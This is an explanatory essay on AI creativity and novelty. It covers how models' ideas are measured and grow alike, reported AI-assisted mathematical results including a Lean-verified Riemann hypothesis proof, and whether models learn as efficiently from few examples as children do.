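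This trade-off may come from training rather than size. The larger models had also received more training in following instructions and reasoning, and Mo and colleagues' translation experiment showed that instruction tuning can reduce variety without any change in size. Nakajima and colleagues looked for signs of this by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely tokens more often. Several small models then produced noticeably more varied words, but Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout changed little. This fits the idea that later training had narrowed these three models' range of words, but the researchers point out that differences in design or data could have the same effect. Comparing models of the same size that were given different amounts of instruction tuning would give a clearer answer.

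These results also depend on how software measures similarity. Nakajima and colleagues repeated their analysis with four kinds of embedding. Three ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, but the fourth gave a substantially different order. In *CreativeBench*, renaming a variable hardly affected the embedding part of the novelty score, but adding enough comments to make a program about four times as long changed it by 0.033, or about 40% of the average difference between different models' solutions to the same problem. Comments don't affect what a program does, so a model that writes more of them could look somewhat more novel without producing better ideas.

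### Good ideas that are all alike

Rating ideas one at a time doesn't show how similar they are to each other. If fifty cafés ask a model for a clever name and it suggests The Daily Grind to all of them, each gets a decent name, but they all get the same one. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which writers who received ideas from AI wrote stories that readers judged to be better and more creative, but that also resembled each other more than the stories of writers who worked alone.

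Patel and colleagues tested whether models from different companies are becoming more alike. They collected answers from 68 models, released between March 2023 and July 2026, to the AUT with ten objects and to 100 open-ended requests from real users. They divided the releases into nine periods and, within each period, measured the distance between different companies' answers to the same prompt. A distance of 0 means the two answers' embeddings point in the same direction.

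On the AUT, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to under 0.40 in the last. On the users' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that no company with many models was driving the trend, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period, and the distance fell every time.

The trend toward greater similarity on the AUT is therefore fairly solid, but its meaning is less clear. Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses into a single embedding, so two long lists can look alike because both cover most of the obvious categories, even if each also contains unusual ideas. Haase and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 listed over 150 uses for a plastic bottle on average, while Gemini 3 Pro listed about 14. If newer models tend to write longer lists, length may explain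 some of the growing similarity. Comparing individual ideas would avoid this problem.

Patel and colleagues suggest that models are becoming less creative, but their data don't establish this. Models could also become more alike because they all get better at finding the same good ideas. The study also doesn't show that model size causes the similarity. Newer models often share training data, and some learn from other models' answers, which would make them more similar whatever their size. Whatever the cause, asking several companies' models for ideas now adds less variety than it did in 2023, at least on this kind of task.

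A single model can also repeat itself, which reduces the benefit of making many attempts in parallel. Haase and colleagues gave 12 models ten prompts about uses for a plastic bottle, with 100 runs of each. Google's Gemma 3 27B repeated specific phrases in 64% of its outputs, while 99.5% of GPT-5.1's ideas were unique. The second figure overstates the variety of GPT-5.1's ideas because the researchers looked for exact matches, so "make a planter" and "use it as a flowerpot" would count as two ideas.

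### Ways to get more original ideas

Changing the prompt can make a model more original without retraining. In Haase and colleagues' experiment, the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in originality, almost as much as the choice of model (41%). One of the best prompts began, "You are the most creative person on the planet." Asking for bold ideas from many fields also helped, as did telling the model to avoid generic ones. Giving an example or asking the model to think step by step made little difference.

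The prompt about being the most creative person greatly helped Grok 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but hardly helped Llama 3.3 70B.

Models trained to reason can also produce somewhat more original ideas. The reasoning version of one large Qwen model scored 3.4% higher for originality than the ordinary version of the same size, but produced 38% fewer ideas. It may have discarded its weaker ideas before answering.

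Some instructions reduce variety by accident. When Haase and colleagues told models not to use titles or colons, the models reused the same simple sentences and produced more than 100 exact duplicates of some common ideas. The average originality of the ideas barely changed, so a test that measured only originality would have missed the effect.

Evolutionary search uses more computing. A program makes many variations of a prompt or a solution, scores them, keeps the best and varies those again. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used a version of AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system from Google DeepMind, to improve the prompts for their programming problems. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's creativity score on combination by 19%, from 0.509 to 0.605, and the average novelty of its working programs from 1.40 to 1.55. Qwen2.5 7B's score rose by only 4%, and its working programs became less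 novel.

They then tried to get some of the benefit without repeating the search. They recorded the numbers inside the Qwen model as it read an ordinary prompt and an evolved one, found the main direction in which the two sets differed, and shifted the model's internal numbers in that direction whenever it wrote a program. This technique, called steering, requires almost no extra computing. Adding it to the evolved prompts raised Qwen's combination score from 0.175 to 0.193. Without the evolved prompts, steering raised the score only from 0.168 to 0.174.

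In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people's originality averaged 2.57 when they worked from a user's need and 2.93 when they borrowed from a random source. The models as a group did not benefit from random sources, perhaps because they already draw on distant subjects. But the two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.12 points when the source was in the more distant half and by 0.24 when it was in the most distant tenth.

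Random sources might increase variety more than originality. If everyone tells a model that it is the most creative person on the planet, they may all get better ideas that still resemble each other. A different source for each person at least gives the model a different starting point, though Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the ideas became more varied.

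## New results in mathematics and science

Solving an open problem in mathematics is a stricter test of novelty than finding a hidden rule or producing unusual ideas. There is no known answer for a model to have memorized, and reviewers can judge a proof by whether it settles the question instead of rating its originality. But the training data may still contain all the pieces of the answer, or an old paper that solved the problem without anyone noticing.

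As recently as 2025, machines made only small advances of this kind. Mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's evolutionary search system, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert might have found any one of these results in a few months.

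In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that outside experts had solved but not yet published. OpenAI estimated in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of the model's proofs were correct. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had studied that question for nearly 80 years.

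Ten more results followed in August, in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The model then rewrote each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes his mixed feelings about one of the ten, on a subject he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school.

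In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a $1 million prize each. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and its model proved that they can break down. The proof took far more computing than the August results, and the newsletter Understanding AI reported that OpenAI had spent millions. It also followed years of human work. Quanta Magazine explains that in 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a situation in which a simpler set of fluid equations might break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumors about where the proof came from. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

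### Thousands of problems, mostly one prompt each

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The percentages in the table are from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

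| | Number | Share of the problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Solutions or progress | 372 | 9% |
| Full solutions, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 6% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |

The model therefore fully solved about one problem in 17. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost 17 times as much, or $1,700 to $17,000.

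Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which are often the easiest results to find by brute force because a program can try many examples and one is enough to disprove a general statement. Most of the others proved or disproved something general by argument. Leech and colleagues judge at least three results to be at the level of work that wins a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

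Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the papers "the beginning, not the completion", as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*.

The success rate depends heavily on who picks the problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, and a different choice of problems could easily explain the drop. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a fairer way to measure it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026, and each AI system gets a fixed budget to prove or disprove them in Lean.

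### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and extends to complex numbers s. The values of s where the function equals zero determine how far the primes differ from their expected pattern. Riemann conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of 1/2.

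In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic reports that it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of all zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Human experts have worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

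On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. To see what such a proof has to show, let Λ(n) be ln p if n is a prime p or one of its powers, and 0 otherwise. Then define

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y

where the sum covers the whole numbers up to y, and γ is about 0.577. The sum depends on the primes, and the other terms subtract what it should be on average. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) always stays within about 0.046√y of 1.838.

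For y = 10, the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute 9.1145 in total, so G(10) = 9.1145 − 23.0259 + 15.7722 = 1.8608. This differs from 1.838 by 0.023, which is within the limit of 0.146 under the hypothesis. A zero with a real part of 0.6 would cause swings of about y^0.6, which would exceed the limit for large enough y.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into three steps:

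- Take a combination of sums like G(y) with positive weights. For any small ε, some such combination stays below y^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout a range from Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such ranges as far out as one likes.
- A zero with a real part above 1/2 would contradict this. For a zero at 0.6, choose ε = 0.01, so that the limit is y^0.59. The swings from the zero would eventually exceed it.
- Zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of 1/2, so if there are none on the right, there are none on the left.

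The last two steps use well-understood methods, and the hard part is proving the limit. Alpöge calls his argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on an easier version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros. If each solution is a tenfold zero, as 3 is for (x − 3)¹⁰, there can be at most 100 solutions. This repetition, called multiplicity, makes the limit tight enough.

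Mathematicians detect a polynomial's repeated roots by differentiating it, but whole numbers have no derivative. Alpöge and Claude replaced this repetition, called multiplicity, with theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with different symmetries, and each lift in a chain partly substitutes for an extra repetition of a root. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the first X numbers, or a thousand lifts for the first million. Alpöge says this is the proposal that will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Theta lifts and Stepanov's method are both decades old. The new idea is to replace part of Stepanov's method with a chain of theta lifts that gets longer as the sum does.

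### Checking a proof that nobody had read

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as a paper. A computer can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, but the code might still prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project blog, had published four checks for AI-written proofs only nine days earlier, in a post called *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied them within a day:

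- The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit his proof.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and got the same proof file.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib.
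- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

Understanding the proof is taking much longer. When Alpöge had it written out in ordinary mathematical language, it ran to more than 250,000 pages. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, cut the Lean version to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page guide for human readers, but it relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a short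 derivation but leaves out the hard limit from the first step. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but at the start of December they could not yet fully explain why.

### Known tools or new concepts

The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October he thought the hypothesis was still out of reach for AI and expected further progress around 2050. Zador recounts both predictions in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and argues that the proof seems, so far, to rely only on existing kinds of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess.

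Tao's second possibility fits the proof better than his first. The proof connects Stepanov's method to theta lifts and draws on several other advanced areas of number theory. In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity. Many celebrated human proofs are combinational too, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which relied on a link others had proposed between two fields.

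The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing. Deep Blue searched through positions by fixed rules, whereas Alpöge describes Claude making specific suggestions that surprised an expert and turned out to be right. His account can't rule out that Claude tried and rejected many others without showing them. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with Move 37, a move by AlphaGo that no expert expected and that helped it beat Lee Sedol.

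Part of the disagreement is about how big an idea must be to count as a new concept. Alpöge calls some of his starting ideas new, and the Lean and Mathlib communities also expect mathematicians to find new ideas in the proof. A useful test is whether other people apply chains of theta lifts to other problems, as they did with Riemann's methods, but that will take years. So far, none of these results has given mathematics a concept on that scale. They do show that a combination of known tools can solve a problem that seemed to need one.

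### Two proofs by research systems

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about when quantum computers are much faster than ordinary ones. Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits while reading as few of them as possible. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one needs. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson recalls getting Tao to spend an hour or two on it. The same post announced a 19-page proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, but it did not settle the question.

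In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the company's research system, running an Anthropic model that is not public, found the proof on the third day of a run. According to Aaronson's post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, Lean has certified the proof, and human experts have gone through and understood it. The length of the run doesn't show how much computing it used, because a system can run many agents at once.

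Google DeepMind's result of December 2 is a proof of one case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*. A team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and software checked the main theorems. The conjecture, which Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in the 1980s, predicts how often each type of class group should occur. A class group measures how badly unique factorization fails in a number system. In ordinary whole numbers, for example, the only way to break 6 into primes is 2 × 3. If we also allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, then 6 is also (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down any further.

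### What people and computing contributed

People chose the problems in these cases, but they gave very different amounts of guidance. Most of the October results needed only a prompt, while the Riemann proof took weeks of work by a specialist who had been preparing for the problem since he was a student.

Alpöge's main contribution was deciding where to look. He recognized one of OpenAI's published arguments as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. He had also seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. His timeline begins on October 6, the day OpenAI released its manuscripts. By the end he was working outside his specialty, and he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He works for the company that makes Claude, so his account of who did what deserves more caution than the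 proof, which others can check.

Claude failed at the same problem in August and succeeded with Alpöge's guidance in November. That suggests his guidance mattered, but the model may also have improved in between. A good test would be to give the November model the original problem with no hints and as much computing power as Alpöge's project used.

These cases give some support to the claim that machines mainly lacked computing power. A system that succeeds on one problem in 17 is very useful if it can try 4,000 problems, which no mathematician could do in a lifetime. But this kind of parallel search covers many problems instead of making many attempts at each one. Run-time compute also averaged only about $200 per solution in August, so its price can't have been what held earlier systems back. The models had improved, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from training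 compute rather than data and methods.

A computer can check a Lean proof, so experts mainly have to check that the theorem is the right one. Only about 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, so people had to find mistakes in the rest by reading. At 722 manuscripts in one day, the supply of qualified readers is a tighter limit than the supply of chips.

### When the check is an experiment

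In biology, testing an idea usually takes longer than having it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes a case from the laboratory of the immunologist Derya Unutmaz. His team had seen a lasting change in human immune cells briefly exposed to a modified form of glucose, and had spent months trying to explain it. Unutmaz showed GPT-5 Pro an unpublished chart of the results.

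Within minutes, the model proposed that the modified sugar was interfering with how cells attach sugar chains to their proteins. It also suggested a test: adding another sugar, mannose, should counteract the effect if the explanation was right. The laboratory's results supported the explanation.

Unutmaz chose the question, his team had produced the data, and testing the answer required a laboratory. One successful experiment is also weaker confirmation than a Lean proof, since the result might have other explanations. The case is a year old, and it comes from a collection meant to show what the model could do, so it doesn't indicate how often such suggestions are right.

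Suppose a newer model proposed explanations for 4,000 biological puzzles and, as in mathematics, about one in 17 was correct. If each test took two weeks, a single laboratory testing them one at a time would need about 150 years to identify the correct ones. More computing power could improve the proposals or rule some out by simulation, but the remaining experiments would still take as long as cells need to grow.

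## Learning from few examples

The strongest rival to the claim that machines mainly lack computing power is the claim that people learn more from fewer examples and keep learning all their lives. Needing fewer examples is a large advantage when experiments are slow, because a scientist who can see a pattern in ten results doesn't have to wait for a thousand.

### Counting a child's words

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, or at most roughly 30 to 40 million by age three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). For the total by age 13, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million words, and *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates 100 million to a billion. Developers train many current language models on 10¹² to 10¹³ words, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*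 (2026). A model trained on 10¹³ words gets about 100,000 times as many as a 13-year-old who has heard 100 million.

This ratio slightly overstates the model's disadvantage, because the model also learns law, medicine and dozens of languages. It is fairer to compare how much text a child and a model need to learn the same skill. *Reading Without a Reader* followed two small models through training and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. After 300 billion tokens, or about 2,300 times a child's 100 million words, the 160-million-parameter model was right 74% of the time and the 410-million-parameter model 81%.

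Could a bigger model make up for having less text? The corrected scaling law for Chinchilla gives a rough answer. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and had a reducible error of 0.157. If the model were infinitely large, the error from its size would vanish, and the number of tokens D needed to match Chinchilla would follow from

2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.157

The formula gives about 190 billion tokens, so a model of unlimited size would cut the text required by a factor of 7.5. Matching a child's 100 million words would take a factor of about 10,000. The formula describes one design that reads each text once, so a better method might need much less text, but adding computing power to the same method would still leave it needing far more than a child.

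### Sight, touch and evolution

Children also see, touch, move and talk to people who respond to them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that when sensory input is counted, a young child has taken in more data than a large language model. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives about 20 megabytes per second through the optic nerves. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes in 10 trillion tokens of training text.

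If he is right, children are not especially efficient learners, and language models have had the wrong data. But raw bytes are a poor measure of information, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next. Children born blind also learn to speak and reason without any visual data. Touch, hearing and conversation may be enough for them, but the volume of visual data can't explain the difference between children and language models.

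A child's word count leaves out evolution, which shaped brains over hundreds of millions of years. However, the genome is too small to pass on much detailed knowledge. It has about three billion letters of four kinds, or about 750 megabytes. Storing the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would take more than 100,000 times as much. Evolution must therefore have supplied mostly compact rules for how the brain grows and learns. In a machine, such rules would count as a better learning method rather than more computing.

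Children also get more out of the same amount of speech as they grow older. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* found this by fitting a model of vocabulary growth to data from many children, and it found no such acceleration in language models. The study offers this difference as one possible explanation of why children need less data than language models, but it does not establish what causes the acceleration.

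### Training models on a child's budget

In the BabyLM challenge, a contest that began in 2023, researchers train language models on about as many words as a child hears. In the standard tracks, teams may use at most 10 million or 100 million words and go through them ten times, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules set no limit on computing power. The 100-million-word collection includes speech to children, everyday conversation, subtitles from children's television and simplified Wikipedia articles, according to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026).

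Alex Warstadt and the other organizers reported in 2023 that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. This means that much of the text used in ordinary training is unnecessary for learning grammar. The contest mostly tested grammar and sentence understanding, so the results don't show that the winners could write software or explain a contract.

Because the contest fixed the data but not the computing power, it is a fairly good test of what helps when text is scarce. *Once Upon a Time* reports that the most promising improvements came from changes in architecture and training objective. For example, the 2025 winner on 10 million words was trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training.

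Learning meaning seems to take more data than learning grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard from 6 to 36 months of age. As the amount of text grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificially generated text. Sight and touch would probably help here, since a child who hears "the cup is hot" can often touch the cup.

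The simpler language that children hear probably doesn't explain how they learn from so few examples. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study of English, French and German in which training language models on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve the models' grammar.

It is less clear what these experiments show about children. Only 39% of the text in the first contest was close to what a child would encounter. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) adds that researchers do not agree on what counts as a realistic collection of text and still dispute whether the tests measure grammar. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little text, a model's behavior also depends heavily on its inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well.

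### Small programs that solve ARC puzzles

ARC puzzles show the solver only a few examples of each rule, so they are a good test of how much a bias can help. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the programmer mvakde describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in the first version of ARC and 7% in the second. The run used less than a hundred-thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute.

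The network learned from about a thousand puzzles, including the solved examples that come with each test puzzle. The training program also recolored, rotated and reflected the grids to make more examples. This technique, called data augmentation, gives the network the human knowledge that a rule such as "fill the closed shape" works the same way in any color or orientation.

Two other choices mattered even more: giving the network each cell's position in the grid, instead of treating the grid as a single line of symbols, and giving each puzzle its own set of adjustable numbers. Removing either one lowered the score from 44% to 24%. Training on each puzzle separately lowered it to 20%, so the network relied heavily on what it learned from other puzzles.

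Case and Danger's program, AlexNot, works without a neural network. It searches for a short program that turns each example's first grid into its second, and favors shorter programs because they are less likely to fit by accident. Hand-written detectors for basic concepts, such as movement and counting, guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger also combined it with the previous year's winning neural network, which had scored 24% on the private puzzles. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

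*BDH-CQ* (2026) takes less than a second per puzzle on one chip, but its developers trained it on large collections of ARC-style puzzles. Two of the systems in the table come from *ARC Prize 2025*.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% | A network built around the symmetries of grids, trained only on the puzzle it is solving |
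| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% | Training puzzles, and a network that revises its answer up to 16 times |
| mvakde's transformer | not given | 44% | 7% | About 1,000 puzzles, augmentation and grid positions |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% | not given | Large collections of similar puzzles |
| AlexNot | none | not given | 13.33% | Hand-written detectors for basic concepts |

According to mvakde, calling the Tiny Recursive Model a 7-million-parameter model understates its size, because its training also adjusts more than 100 million numbers that represent individual puzzles.

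These systems are good evidence that a suitable bias can replace a great deal of computing and data. But their designers knew what kind of puzzle the systems would face, so the results do little to show that anyone knows how to build a general learner this way. None of the systems could learn a card game. They also score far below the best language models, and the three with scores on both versions do much worse on the second.

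### A proof that learning from data cannot work

Some researchers think no amount of computing could make up for the lack of a suitable bias. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that learning human-like behavior from data is intractable, meaning the time or data required becomes unattainable as situations grow more complex. They accept that the mind is a form of computation, so they dispute that scaling will lead to human-level AI, not that such AI is possible in principle.

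They imagine an engineer who can collect as many pairs of situations and human behaviors as she likes. The data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, and a program that behaves like a human is guaranteed to exist. She only has to find a program A, no larger than her computer's memory, that does slightly better than chance:

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of behaviors a human might show in that situation. If a human might show 5 of 100 possible behaviors, a random choice has a 5% chance of matching one of them, and a program that does so 5.1% of the time may be good enough. The margin over chance, ε(n), may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The program's developer doesn't have to succeed every time.

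The proof is by contradiction. If a fast learning method for this task existed, it could distinguish data sources for which some small program predicts every answer perfectly from those for which no small program does better than chance. A researcher could run the method on samples from a source known to be one of these two kinds, then test the program it finds on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, the source would have to be the first kind, and if repeated runs failed, it would probably be the second. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two kinds apart is intractable, so the fast method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

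Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in this argument. The engineer's method has to work on human behavior, but the proof applies it to any source of data that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learned human behavior well and failed on some other sources would not contradict Hirahara's result. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every such source, which computer scientists already knew.

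He adds that the same proof would show that a computer can't learn to classify ordinary photographs, which computers have done well since 2012. Photographs are learnable because they have structure, and the first successful networks had a bias that suited that structure. Human behavior has structure too. For instance, someone predicting a person's chess moves can rule out illegal ones.

Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behavior mathematically and show that this particular behavior is hard to learn. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and researchers may never find a bias good enough for learning everything people do.

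### Learning that lasts

A language model can learn a new card game from a few paragraphs of rules. The rules stay in the prompt, and attention lets the model draw on them as it plays, but its parameters do not change, so the learning does not carry over to a new conversation. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, explains that developers freeze a model's parameters when they release it. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up stored notes.

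The obvious remedy is to keep training the model after release, which researchers call continual learning. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which changing the parameters to learn one task can harm performance on earlier tasks. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, so making models larger does not solve the problem by itself. Another study it cites found that some of the apparent loss was recoverable.

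Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether systems with frozen parameters improve with experience. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure names and inconsistent price formats. An agent that remembers what it worked out earlier should need fewer searches, at least until the database changes halfway through. The researchers ran each system with and without its memory and calculated

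gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing, or 25%. The best gain over six fields was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history left in the prompt. Giving the same model a notepad lowered the gain to 18.2%. Systems often failed to correct early mistakes even when feedback pointed them out. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

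*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared learning by keeping notes with learning by changing the model's parameters. The learner met 25 types of grid puzzle over 200 rounds, and each type recurred with new grids. It lost points for wrong answers and for requesting examples. Afterwards, the researchers tested it on the same types and on 100 new ones, and measured how many fewer points it lost than a copy that remembered nothing. The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters.

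| What the learner kept | Cost saved on familiar types | Cost saved on new types |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Old examples, replayed automatically | 37% | −1% |
| One program for each type of puzzle | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to its parameters | 57% | 29% |

Only changing the model's parameters helped with new types of puzzle. The comparison somewhat favors this method, because the model learned by imitating a stronger model that had expert instructions. Part of the improvement also came from learning to use the harness, since before this training the model solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness and 31 in a simpler setup. After training, it solved 47 to 52, more than in either setup before, so it had also learned something about the puzzles.

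A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, saved 62% to 72% on familiar types when the researchers told it exactly what to store, but still saved nothing measurable on new ones.

No method yet handles every part of continual learning well. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same model, which had 8 billion parameters. One method, which rewrote the model's instructions, raised its score on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the next subject, biology. Training the model to stay close to its earlier answers preserved old skills but was poor at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was best at replacing them, though unreliable rewards easily disrupted it.

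*Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) calls lasting memory without full retraining one of the field's central open problems. The essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that a solution may be closer than most people assume. The results so far fit either view. Changing a model's parameters clearly works on a small scale, but nobody has published a reliable way to do it for a frontier model in daily use.

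### Is experience the missing ingredient?

Richard Sutton, whose *The Bitter Lesson* made the case for general methods that use more computation, is a prominent critic of language models. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal by which to tell good actions from bad ones. He expects systems that learn continually from their own actions to overtake language models. His objection is to how language models learn, and the systems he favors might well use even more computing.

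Reinforcement learning already answers part of his objection, because a model that writes code and is trained on whether the code works is learning from the consequences of its actions. But this learning normally stops when the developer releases the model.

LeCun also thinks language models are the wrong design. He wants machines to learn how the world behaves from video and action, and then plan by predicting what their actions will do. He often gives the example of a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

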